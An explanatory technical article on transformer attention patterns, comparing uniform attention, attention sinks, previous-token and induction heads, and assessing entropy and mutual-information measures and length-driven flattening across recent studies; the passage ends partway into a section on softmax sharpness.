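# Uniform Attention and Information Integration in Transformer Attention Patterns

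## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and today's large language models build on it. The two parts of a typical layer are a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately, and attention, which carries information from one token to another. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that attention is the only part of the architecture that moves information between tokens.

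Attention uses explicit numerical weights, so anyone with access to a model can print them as a table. Vaswani and colleagues printed such tables in their appendix and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. But a table is hard to interpret when every token gives some weight to many others. The model may be drawing together information from all over the text, or it may be weighting everything about equally without singling anything out. Because of how attention is calculated, the same weights fit both readings.

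### How one head works

An attention layer consists of several heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. The original model had eight per layer. A head multiplies the vector $x_i$ of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value vector:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Queries and keys serve for matching. The value vector is what a token contributes to the head's output when another token attends to it. To find out how well token $j$ matches what token $i$ is looking for, the head takes the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$ and divides it by the square root of the key's length $d_k$:

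$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \ \text{ for } j \le i, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ for } j > i$$

The division keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradients in the next step too small to learn from. The minus infinity implements the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A model trained to predict the next token needs this mask because otherwise it could attend to the token it is supposed to predict.

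The softmax function then turns each row of scores into attention weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. All the weights of one head for one input form the attention map, with one row for each attending token and zeros wherever the mask applies. With these weights the head averages the value vectors and passes the result through a fourth learned matrix:

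$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Finally the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector the token already had, $x_i + \sum_h o_i^{(h)}$. This addition is the residual connection, and thanks to it a token keeps its earlier content even when the heads contribute little or nothing. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that does not affect the argument.)

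*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that these equations describe two separable parts of a head's computation. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens the head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it moves from them. In a model that has only attention layers, if one records all the attention maps and runs the model again with those maps held fixed, the output is a linear function of the input tokens. An attention map shows which tokens the head reads from but leaves out the value vectors and the output matrix.

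### Each row must sum to one

Softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, however good or bad the matches are.

Suppose the third token of a text has scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 for the three tokens it may attend to. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The weights therefore depend only on the differences between the scores. Three equal scores give weights of one third each whether the tokens are all excellent matches or all worthless ones, so a flat row could mean that all of these tokens matter or that none of them does.

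A head with no relevant information to retrieve must therefore still place its weight somewhere. It can spread the weight over many tokens, which makes its output an average of their value vectors, or it can put the weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. Large language models do the latter on a large scale. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the surplus usually goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. A token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that a single softmax layer needs a sink for at least one simple task.

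### Four reference patterns

The main cases can be compared using a sequence of eight tokens: a start marker, "Aunt", "Sally", a comma, "Aunt", "Mary", a comma, "Aunt". It is a variant of a prompt about an Aunt Sally that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used to study Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The table shows how four idealised heads distribute each token's attention. If a cell names only one token, that token receives a weight of 1.

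| Attending token | Uniform attention | Perfect sink | Previous-token head | Content-selecting head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start marker) | token 1 | token 1 | token 1 | token 1 |
| 2 "Aunt" | 1/2 on each of 1–2 | token 1 | token 1 | token 1 |
| 3 "Sally" | 1/3 on each of 1–3 | token 1 | token 2 | token 1 |
| 4 comma | 1/4 on each of 1–4 | token 1 | token 3 | token 1 |
| 5 "Aunt" | 1/5 on each of 1–5 | token 1 | token 4 | token 3 |
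| 6 "Mary" | 1/6 on each of 1–6 | token 1 | token 5 | token 1 |
| 7 comma | 1/7 on each of 1–7 | token 1 | token 6 | token 5 |
| 8 "Aunt" | 1/8 on each of 1–8 | token 1 | token 7 | 1/2 on token 3, 1/2 on token 6 |

Uniform attention gives equal weight to every token that the mask allows, so the weights in row $i$ are all $1/i$. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines a position as a sink to within $ε$ if every attending token under consideration gives it a weight of at least $1-ε$. The sink is perfect if $ε$ is 0. Softmax can only approach a perfect sink, because it gives every token with a finite score a weight above zero.

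The previous-token head attends one step back, except at the first token, which can attend only to itself. The head can do this without using the tokens' meanings, because transformers use position when computing attention scores. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, list schemes that add position information to the token vectors, schemes that add a term depending on the distance between two tokens, and the rotary scheme, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Any of these lets a head give more weight to tokens at a fixed distance.

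The content-selecting head is an induction head, a type that Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers. It attends to whatever came right after an earlier copy of the current token. The second "Aunt" attends to "Sally", and the second comma attends to the "Aunt" that followed the first comma. The last "Aunt" has two earlier copies, so it divides its weight between "Sally" and "Mary", the two names that might come next, given the text so far. Tokens without an earlier copy attend to token one, as Elhage and colleagues observed, so five of the eight rows are identical to those of the perfect sink.

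Real heads are less clear-cut than this. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) displays four maps from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, processing exam questions. One is a clear first-token sink, one is broadly uniform (a type found mainly in the lower layers), one shows each token attending to itself, and one has sparse, scattered weights. Because these maps were chosen for display, they don't show how common such clean cases are. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined all 1,024 heads of the language model Mistral-7B as it processed passages from four novels. About 60 percent of all attention weight fell on sinks, defined broadly to include newlines and the first 64 positions of each passage. Of the remainder, the previous token received 8.1 percent. Oskin sorted this remainder into twelve operations, such as reading the previous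 token or reading distant content words. In the median head, the leading operation accounted for only 23 percent of the remainder, and by that measure 1,005 of the heads were diffuse mixtures. These results cover one model and one kind of prose, but they suggest that most heads lie somewhere between the patterns in the table's columns.

These reference patterns are enough to show the problem with treating densely connected maps as a sign that a model is combining information. Eight tokens make 28 pairs. The uniform head links all 28 without selecting any, while the previous-token head links only 7 but gives each token the content of its neighbour. Ranking the heads by density puts the uniform head far above the previous-token head, and puts the previous-token head level with the perfect sink, which also links 7 pairs.

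### Three things that "integration" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the word "integrates." Saying that a head integrates information can mean that its weights depend on content, that its output depends jointly on several tokens, or that later computation uses that output. One of these can be true of a head without the others. An attention map gives direct evidence only about whether the weights depend on content, and even that requires comparing maps across inputs, because a single map shows little about it.

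Row 8 of the content-selecting head shows why. Its weight is on tokens 3 and 6, but a head hard-wired to attend five and two places back would produce the same row. Replacing the second "Aunt" with "Uncle" leaves the last "Aunt" with only one earlier copy, so all its weight goes to "Sally". "Uncle" has no earlier copy, so its weight goes to the start marker. The hard-wired head's pattern does not change, and neither do the uniform, sink and previous-token patterns.

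Comparison can correct a first impression of what a head does. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the preceding token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. On a text without apostrophes, its map would look the same as a permanent sink's. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues traced heads that attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt". On the map, this looks like plain previous-token behaviour, but the scores came mostly from a match between a "first name" representation at "Sally" and a "title preceding a name" representation at "Aunt", although the analysis left out the contribution of position. A flat row can also depend on the input. Ran-Milo's task requires a head to output the plain average of the tokens so far when a trigger token appears, and nothing at any other position.

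Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, use a head's average behaviour as the baseline for what is normal. They record how much attention the head gives, on average over a large body of text, from one word type to another, and then measure how far its output in a particular context departs from what these averages predict. The departure comes from unusual weights and from value vectors that have taken on meaning from their surroundings. Early in the training of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, the researchers could replace every head by its average with almost no loss in prediction accuracy, at least for frequent words. This stopped working around the time induction appeared. Until then, the weights varied with the words in the text but amounted to a fixed table of affinities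 between words. Attention of this kind depends on content only in a weak sense, so it helps to know whether a claim that attention depends on content means this or something stronger.

A head also does not need variable weights to be useful. Adler and colleagues cite an experiment in which Raganato and colleagues replaced all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model with fixed positional patterns, with no loss of translation quality.

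A head's output depends jointly on two tokens when the effect of one depends on the other. If the attention weights are fixed, a change $δ$ in the vector of token $j$ shifts the head's output at token $i$ by $A_{ij} W_O W_V δ$, whatever the other tokens are. A uniform head's output at token 8 therefore draws on all eight tokens, but each contributes independently with a weight of one eighth, and any interaction between them has to come from a later, non-linear part of the network. In the content-selecting head, by contrast, swapping "Aunt" for "Uncle" at position 5 doubled the contribution of "Sally" at position 3.

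The perfect sink fails this test completely because, under the causal mask, token one can attend only to itself. Its vector contains nothing from the rest of the text, and the head gives every token that same vector. If token one is always the same start marker, the vector is also the same for every text. The case is less clear without a causal mask. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which apply attention in both directions between patches of an image. They found some sinks with negligible value vectors and others that sent a substantial shared vector to all patches. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in an attention map.

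A head's attention map would look the same whether or not later components used the head's output, and the previous-token head is the best illustration. Oskin took the sixteen heads in Mistral-7B that carry most of the previous-token attention and turned them into rules for guessing the next word. The rules added almost nothing to a simple forecast from word counts, but this doesn't show that the heads are dispensable, because an induction head needs the kind of information they supply. For the last "Aunt" to find "Sally", the vector of "Sally" must already contain the information that "Aunt" came before it. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a previous-token head in the layer below had put it there.

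Researchers have to intervene on a model to establish that it uses a head's output. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow and found heads whose attention to "banana" depended on whether the stated colour fitted. When they suppressed the representation of "yellow" and injected "red" into the input of these heads, the attention shifted and the model's answer changed from yes to no. Here the attention weights depended on content, the heads' output depended on the colour and the fruit together, and the answer depended on that output. The evidence comes from selected prompts in one model, and the researchers call their conclusion preliminary. They had to decompose the attention scores and run a causal experiment to get this evidence, because the attention map alone does not provide it.

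## Measuring spread with entropy

Researchers usually start with Shannon entropy to measure how widely a head spreads its attention. In information theory, entropy describes how evenly a probability distribution covers its possible outcomes. The attention weights in a row are never negative and sum to 1, so entropy applies to them too. Only a uniform row reaches the maximum, so entropy identifies uniform attention reliably, but lower values are harder to interpret.

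### Row entropy and the effective number of tokens

The row entropy of token $i$ is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \log_2 A_{ij}$$

where weights of zero contribute nothing. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Row entropy is 0 when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 i$ when all $i$ visible tokens have equal weight. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens, $2^{H_i}$, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. In the eight-token example above, the last row of the uniform head has an entropy of 3 bits, or 8 effective tokens. The content-selecting head gives half its weight to "Sally" and half to "Mary", which makes 1 bit, or 2 effective tokens.

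An attention head uses its weights to average the value vectors of all the tokens, not to pick one token at random. High row entropy therefore means that the average is broad, and the model may still be quite certain of its answer. Elsewhere, entropy often stands for uncertainty about which outcome will occur, and some authors apply this meaning to attention. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), for example, describes attention entropy as a measure of "reasoning uncertainty".

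The maximum grows with the number of visible tokens, so a common step is to divide by it:

$$\tilde H_i = \frac{H_i}{\log_2 i} \quad \text{for } i > 1$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues compute it only for the last token because, they argue, this token draws on the whole preceding context to predict the next one. Averaging over all rows of a causal model requires first dividing each row's entropy by that row's maximum possible entropy. Averaging the entropies of the uniform head's eight rows and then dividing by $\log_2 8$ gives 0.64, even though every row is flat.

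Even the correctly normalised value means different things at different lengths. A value of 0.5 corresponds to the square root of the number of visible tokens, so it means 8 effective tokens out of 64 but 64 out of 4,096. Chen and colleagues call a head high-entropy if it stays above 0.5 on each of eleven benchmarks, whose average inputs range from 78 to 3,760 tokens. That threshold works out at about 9 effective tokens for the shortest inputs and 61 for the longest. Their limit for low-entropy heads, 0.06, corresponds to between 1.3 and 1.6 effective tokens. (Attention also tends to flatten as contexts get longer, which the next section explains.)

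### A flat row behind a sink

Suppose the eighth token gives 0.8 of its attention to a sink and divides the other 0.2 equally among the remaining seven tokens, about 0.029 each. The head favors no token except the sink, since removing the sink and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 makes each weight exactly 1/7. Yet the row entropy is 1.28 bits, or 2.4 effective tokens, which looks like fairly selective attention. A row with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three tokens has almost the same entropy, 1.30 bits.

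The reason becomes clear if one splits the entropy into two parts. If the sink's share is $s$, then

$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h(s) = -s\log_2 s - (1-s)\log_2(1-s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the entropy of the split between the sink and everything else, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling. In the example, $h(0.8)$ is 0.72 bits. The remainder has the highest entropy that seven tokens allow, 2.81 bits, but contributes only a fifth of that to the total. With a sink share of 0.99, the whole row has an entropy of just 0.11 bits, or 1.08 effective tokens, even when the remainder is flat. Sinks received about 60 percent of all attention weight in Oskin's measurements of Mistral-7B, so the correction can be large in practice.

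*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) makes the same correction for a different reason. Its models divide an image into 64 patches and add a classification token, which collects information for the final prediction. Because this token has no position in the image, the paper drops it and rescales each row before computing the row's entropy. After rescaling, however, a row with 99 percent of its weight on the dropped token counts as much as a row with 1 percent there, even though the remaining weights in the first row barely affect the head's output. Reporting the sink's share together with the entropy of the remaining weights is safer.

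Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes Shannon entropy, offers another way to detect a flat remainder. Aizawa and Igaue (2026), in *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning*, apply it to attention. For an order $α$ other than 1 it is

$$H_α = \frac{1}{1-α}\,\log_2 \sum_j A_{ij}^{\,α}$$

and it approaches Shannon entropy as $α$ approaches 1. Higher orders give more influence to the large weights, lower orders to the small ones. The table gives the effective number of tokens, $2^{H_α}$, for three rows with eight visible tokens.

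| Row | Order ½ | Order 1 (Shannon) | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on the sink, the rest equal | 4.32 | 2.43 | 1.55 |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three tokens | 2.68 | 2.45 | 2.17 |
| Uniform | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first two rows have nearly the same Shannon entropy. Entropies of other orders distinguish them, because the first row has a high peak and a long flat tail, so its effective number falls steeply as the order rises.

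### Where the weight goes

Row entropy also ignores which tokens have the weight, so swapping the weights of any two tokens leaves it unchanged. In the perfect sink and in the previous-token head, every row puts all its weight on one token, so both have a row entropy of 0. Yet only the previous-token head carries information from one part of the text to another. Real heads only approach 0, but low entropy still doesn't distinguish these patterns. Chen and colleagues described low-entropy heads in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B as showing attention-sink behaviour and as focusing on nearby tokens.

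One remedy is to measure how far away the attended tokens are. The attention distance of a row is the average distance to each token, weighted by attention. For the eighth token, it is 7 in the perfect sink and 1 in the previous-token head, so it separates the two. But it doesn't separate the uniform head from the content-selecting head, which attends five and two places back, because both have an average distance of 3.5 in the eighth row. Row entropy does distinguish these heads, since it is 3 bits for the uniform head and 1 bit for the content-selecting head.

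Santiago Toledo and Martínez used both measures to study how training affects attention in small vision transformers with about 2.4 million parameters. They trained the models on three image collections, keeping the architecture and optimiser fixed while varying how they altered the images and labels. A modern training recipe made attention in the early layers both more local and more concentrated. On CIFAR-100, one of the three collections, the lowest average distance of any head fell from 0.316 to 0.008, on a scale where 1 is the diagonal of the image. Most of this drop came from CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. The lowest distance was never above 0.024 with CutMix and never below 0.210 without it. How widely a head spreads its attention can therefore depend on training details unrelated to the input.

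A second remedy is to measure how much attention each token receives. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*, average the attention each token receives from all the others and take the entropy of the result. They also call this attention entropy, but it differs from row entropy. On the eight-token example, it is 0 bits for the perfect sink and 2.75 bits for the previous-token head, so it distinguishes them. But it is 2.55 bits for uniform attention, which is close to the value for the previous-token head. Most tokens receive some attention in both patterns, and the measure does not show whether that attention comes from one other token or from many.

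The uniform head's entropy stays below the maximum of 3 bits because of the causal mask. All eight tokens can attend to token 1, but only token 8 can attend to token 8. Token 1 therefore receives 34 percent of the attention and token 8 receives 1.6 percent, even though each row gives equal weight to every token the mask allows.

The shared name causes confusion. Zhou and colleagues write that higher entropy means more clustering on specific tokens, but their formula gives the reverse. Aizawa and Igaue's abstract describes image patches that "receive" concentrated attention, but their formula measures the attention that each patch gives. Readers who compare results on attention entropy need to check the formula in each paper.

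### Mutual information between positions

Subtracting one kind of entropy from the other gives a more informative measure. Write $\bar A$ for the average of a map's $n$ rows, which is the same thing as the average attention each token receives. The mutual information between attending and attended position is

$$I = H(\bar A) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

It measures how much the attending position reveals about the attended position when all attending positions are weighted equally. It is 0 when all rows are the same and high when each row is concentrated on a different token. The table shows its value for the four reference patterns.

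| Head | Entropy of the average row | Average row entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | 2.55 | 1.91 | 0.63 |
| Perfect sink | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous-token head | 2.75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Content-selecting head | 1.50 | 0.13 | 1.38 |

The values are in bits and are computed from the maps alone. Unlike either entropy, mutual information separates the previous-token head from both the sink and uniform attention. The 0.63 bits for uniform attention come entirely from the causal mask. Later tokens can attend to more positions than earlier ones, so the rows differ even though each spreads its attention evenly. Without the mask, uniform attention would score exactly 0. For causal models, it makes sense to compare a head's score with the score for uniform causal attention at the same length.

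A high score still doesn't show that a head responds to what the text means. A head reaches the maximum, 3 bits for eight tokens, if every token attends only to itself, but such a head moves no information between tokens. The fixed previous-token head has the next-highest score in the table above, much higher than that of the head that selects by content.

Feinglass and Yang (2021), in *SMURF*, ran into this problem in practice. They wanted to judge the quality of image captions from the attention maps of language models such as BERT, whose tokens can attend in both directions. They scored each head by its mutual information, normalised by the entropies of the two positions. They found that the highest-scoring heads "depend very little on the input" and passed information through. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how many heads this applied to.

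The researchers solved this by taking the highest-scoring head in each layer and then the median over the layers, which removed layers whose scores barely changed. They then took 25 sentences from Wikipedia and gradually replaced their words with random ones. In both BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, the combined score tracked the amount of replacement until about 10 percent of the tokens had changed, and in RoBERTa it continued to do so beyond that. As with the maps themselves, one therefore has to compare a head's attention across several texts.

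The same formula can do this if one averages over texts instead of positions. When "Uncle" replaces the second "Aunt", the last row of the content-selecting head changes from an even split between tokens 3 and 6 to token 3 alone. The average of the two rows gives three quarters to token 3 and one quarter to token 6, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The average of the two rows' entropies is 0.5 bits. The difference of 0.31 bits measures how much the head's attention depends on the text. For the hard-wired head that attends five and two places back, the difference is 0. The comparison requires texts whose positions correspond, as they do here, where only one word changes. Otherwise, differences in length and layout add to the score.

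### How entropy changes with depth

Broad attention appears to be more common in a model's early layers. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) described heads with broad attention in BERT's lower layers, which fits the uniform maps from Gemma-3-4B mentioned above.

Chen and colleagues measured row entropy in every layer of three small language models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA3.2-1B. They sampled 100 inputs from each of eleven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, programming and long documents, and averaged the last token's normalised entropy over the heads in each layer. Entropy changes in three phases. It falls sharply in the first layers, rises gradually and then declines in the middle layers, and rises again before a final drop in the deep layers. The pattern was much the same for all tasks and all three models.

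The two Qwen models also resembled each other head by head, although one is almost three times as large. The researchers attribute this to the models' shared architecture, since both have 28 layers with 16 heads each. LLaMA3.2-1B has 16 layers with 32 heads, and its pattern looked different. But the Qwen models are from the same family, so similar training could also explain the resemblance. If a layer's average entropy is so stable across tasks, it reveals little about how the model is handling a particular input.

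Zhou and colleagues describe a pattern of "concentration - dispersion - concentration" over the layers of Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. This pattern cannot be matched directly with the three phases because the researchers measured the attention that tokens receive. A layer full of previous-token heads would be concentrated by row entropy but dispersed by their measure. They show the pattern only as a curve and describe high entropy as clustering, so there is some doubt about which layers are concentrated. Their comparison with an untrained model is more informative. With random weights, the model showed no attention concentration, so concentration develops during training.

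Chen and colleagues observed this directly when they trained a model of about 573 million parameters from scratch. Row entropy fell in most layers. (If it falls too far, training can become unstable, a problem known as entropy collapse.) Heads within the same layer diverged from one another, quickly in deep layers and more slowly in shallow ones. In the first layer, however, the normalised entropy of every head stayed close to 1 throughout training. Untrained heads also typically start close to 1, because their scores are all close to zero. Entropy alone therefore cannot show whether such a head has learned to compute a broad average or has learned very little.

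### What high-entropy heads contribute

Chen and colleagues are confident that high-entropy heads matter, and describe them as hubs that bring together information from across the text. Four heads in Qwen3-0.6B met their criterion for high entropy on all eleven benchmarks, and three met the criterion for low entropy. In the attention maps they display, the high-entropy heads give much of their weight to scattered tokens that are relevant to the problem, rather than weighting everything equally. The researchers then disabled each group and compared the results with four sets of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the scores on the five benchmarks used for this test.

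| Benchmark | Full model | Without high-entropy heads | Without low-entropy heads | Without random heads (four sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0–37.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on long texts) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2–14.5 |
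| NIAH_MK (finding facts in long texts) | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0–84.0 |

The damage to mathematics and general knowledge is far greater than in any comparison. But three of the four high-entropy heads are in the first layer and the fourth is in the second, so everything the model computes later depends on them. Only one of the random sets contains a first-layer head, and it contains just one. Another includes the high-entropy head from layer two, and disabling that set did little harm, which suggests that the loss comes mainly from the three first-layer heads. The experiment shows that this group of early heads is important, but showing that entropy is the reason would require disabling the same number of lower-entropy heads at the same depth. If these heads specialise in gathering scattered information, it is also odd that the loss was smallest on the tasks with long texts.

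Another experiment in the same paper controls for depth. The researchers trained versions of their own model in which one layer applied two of its heads a second time, either the two with the highest entropy or the two with the lowest. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 23.97, where lower means better prediction. Repeating the high-entropy heads gave 23.45 in layer 2, compared with 23.50 for the low-entropy heads. The corresponding scores were 23.49 and 23.51 in layer 8, and 23.50 and 23.80 in layer 16. Repeating high-entropy heads was better in all three layers, but in layers 2 and 8 the advantage was much smaller than the benefit of repeating any heads at all. Each result also comes from a single training run, so only the difference in layer 16 looks substantial.

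Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that repeated attention settles faster when tokens give little weight to themselves, and that high entropy limits how much weight a token can give to itself. But this limit does not rank heads correctly. In the eight-token example, the weights that tokens give to themselves add up to 2.72 for uniform attention but only 1 for the perfect sink and the previous-token head, where only the first token attends to itself. By this criterion, the two heads with zero entropy should settle faster than the head with the highest entropy.

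Other researchers, by contrast, treat high entropy as a sign of redundancy. Chen and colleagues cite Choi and colleagues (2025), who used entropy and a measure of each head's importance to decide which heads to remove, and who reported stable performance after removing high-entropy heads. Chen and colleagues object that this work tested only simple sentiment classification. Aizawa and Igaue likewise treat high-entropy image patches as redundant. In the vision transformer DeiT-S, they noticed that patches showing an object tended to have low row entropy and background patches high row entropy, so they dropped the high-entropy patches to save computation.

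Their results were mixed. On ImageNet-100, a general image-recognition benchmark, the full model reached 86.74 percent accuracy. Keeping 70 percent of the patches at each pruning step gave 86.72 percent with Rényi entropy of order 10, 86.14 with Shannon entropy and 86.46 with EViT, an existing method based on attention weights. On a dataset of flower photographs, EViT beat Shannon entropy at all seven pruning levels. The results would probably be more consistent if high entropy reliably indicated either integration or redundancy.

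Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) compared whole models in *Integral Transformer*. They trained four models of 125 million parameters, one with ordinary attention and three with modified attention that puts less weight on uninformative tokens such as punctuation and the start marker. They measured the row entropy of the last token on 1,600 text samples. Ordinary attention had the lowest entropy and an average benchmark score of 39.8. Two of the modified designs, Cog and Differential, had the highest entropy and scored 40.3 and 40.5. The researchers' own design had entropy in between in most layers and the best score, 41.2, so scores did not simply rise with entropy. However, the designs differ in more than their entropy. Cog and Differential also allow negative weights, for which Shannon entropy is undefined, so their entropy values depend on how one first converts those weights into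 shares.

Broad attention might go together with uncertain answers. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, examined both in four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters as they answered the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They recorded attention entropy and output entropy, which is the entropy of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. The word "uncertainty" fits output entropy because the model has to settle on one token.

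| Model | Attention entropy | Output entropy | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.402 | 0.678 | 133 |
| Qwen-1.7B | 1.966 | 0.374 | 431 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 1.896 | 0.124 | 26 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.809 | 0.570 | 360 |

Gemma had the highest values on both measures, but LLaMA combined the lowest attention entropy with the second-highest output entropy. (Adeseye and colleagues write that DeepSeek had the lowest attention entropy, but their table gives a lower value for LLaMA.) Four models are too few to establish a relationship, and differences in text length make them harder to compare. At the end of an average answer, DeepSeek had 42 visible tokens, counting the prompt, and Qwen had 454, so the maximum possible row entropy was much higher for Qwen. The figures within each model don't suggest a close link either. Output entropy was low for most tokens and occasionally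 very high, while attention entropy varied much less and had no comparable spikes. Adeseye and colleagues conclude that differences in attention between the models are independent of differences in output entropy.

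## Why attention turns flat in long contexts and too sharp in training

How evenly a head spreads its attention depends on how many tokens it can attend to and how far apart their scores are. Longer contexts add tokens, which flattens a row of attention weights. Training can drive the scores apart, which sharpens it. Either effect can go far enough to harm a model. Both also change row entropy, sometimes by a lot, and these changes are not evidence of how the head processes a particular text.

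### A limit on the largest weight

Take a row with $n$ visible tokens whose scores differ by at most $Δ$. If the highest score is $M$, every other score is at least $M-Δ$, so the softmax denominator is at least $e^{M} + (n-1)e^{M-Δ}$. Dividing numerator and denominator by $e^{M-Δ}$ gives a limit on the largest weight:

$$A_{\max} \le \frac{e^{Δ}}{n-1+e^{Δ}}$$

Nakanishi (2025) derives this bound in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* and calls the decline "attention fading". A row reaches the bound when one token has the top score and all the others tie at the bottom. The table shows such a row with $Δ = 5$, where the top token gets about 148 times the weight of any other.

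| Visible tokens | Weight on the top token | Row entropy (bits) | Normalised entropy | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 3.62 | 0.55 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.23 | 0.93 | 601 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 13.20 | 0.99 | 9,430 |

The head favours its target equally strongly in all four cases, but its attention looks sharp with 10 tokens and nearly uniform with 10,000. Dividing the entropy by its maximum doesn't remove the effect, since the normalised value also rises from 0.15 to 0.99. Under the 0.5 threshold that *Sparse Growing Transformer* used, this head would become high-entropy somewhere between 10 and 100 tokens.

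Spread can therefore grow with length alone, so comparing raw attention maps or entropies from texts of different lengths is misleading. Ratios of weights within a row are safer because the softmax denominator cancels, leaving $A_{ij}/A_{ik} = e^{s_{ij}-s_{ik}}$. This ratio is 148 at every length in the table.

The bound implies that a token must outscore the lowest-scoring token by at least $\ln(n-1)$ to hold half of the attention weight. This minimum lead is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million.

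The limit applies to single tokens; a group of tokens that grows with the text can keep a fixed share of the attention. Suppose 1 percent of the tokens in any text are relevant and each scores 5 higher than the rest. Together they receive 60 percent of the attention at every length. In a text of 10,000 tokens, each of the 100 relevant tokens gets only 0.6 percent, so the attention map looks flat even though most of the weight is on relevant tokens. Flattening is mainly a problem for tasks where the answer depends on a few tokens, however long the text.

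### Flattening in trained models

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call such tasks sharp. Finding the maximum of a list is sharp because the output equals one item, unlike an average, which depends on every item. They proved that a transformer made of softmax attention and continuous feed-forward layers must eventually lose its sharpness as inputs get longer, if those inputs come from a finite vocabulary. The proof shows that the scores cannot keep growing with length. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a bounded region, continuous layers map bounded regions to bounded regions, and attention only takes averages within them. Queries, keys and the differences between scores therefore stay bounded however long the text is. By the bound above, every attention weight then approaches zero as the text grows. This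 result does not apply to heads that attend only to a fixed window of nearby tokens.

The length at which attention turns flat depends on the spread of the scores. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two Gemma models. The gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model. With a gap of 5.7, the largest possible weight at that length is about 7 percent. But the widest gap in the 2B model was 14.8, enough for one token to receive more than 99 percent of the weight. For a sink to receive 80 percent of the weight in a row of 4,000 tokens, its score must be about 9.7 higher than the others, so heads with strong sinks must have much wider gaps than the average head. Some heads in a model can therefore be nearly flat at a length where others are still sharp.

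The researchers also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. In training, it saw sets of at most 16 items. As the sets grew beyond 16 items, its attention spread out and its accuracy fell, as these averages over ten training runs show.

| Items in the set | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |
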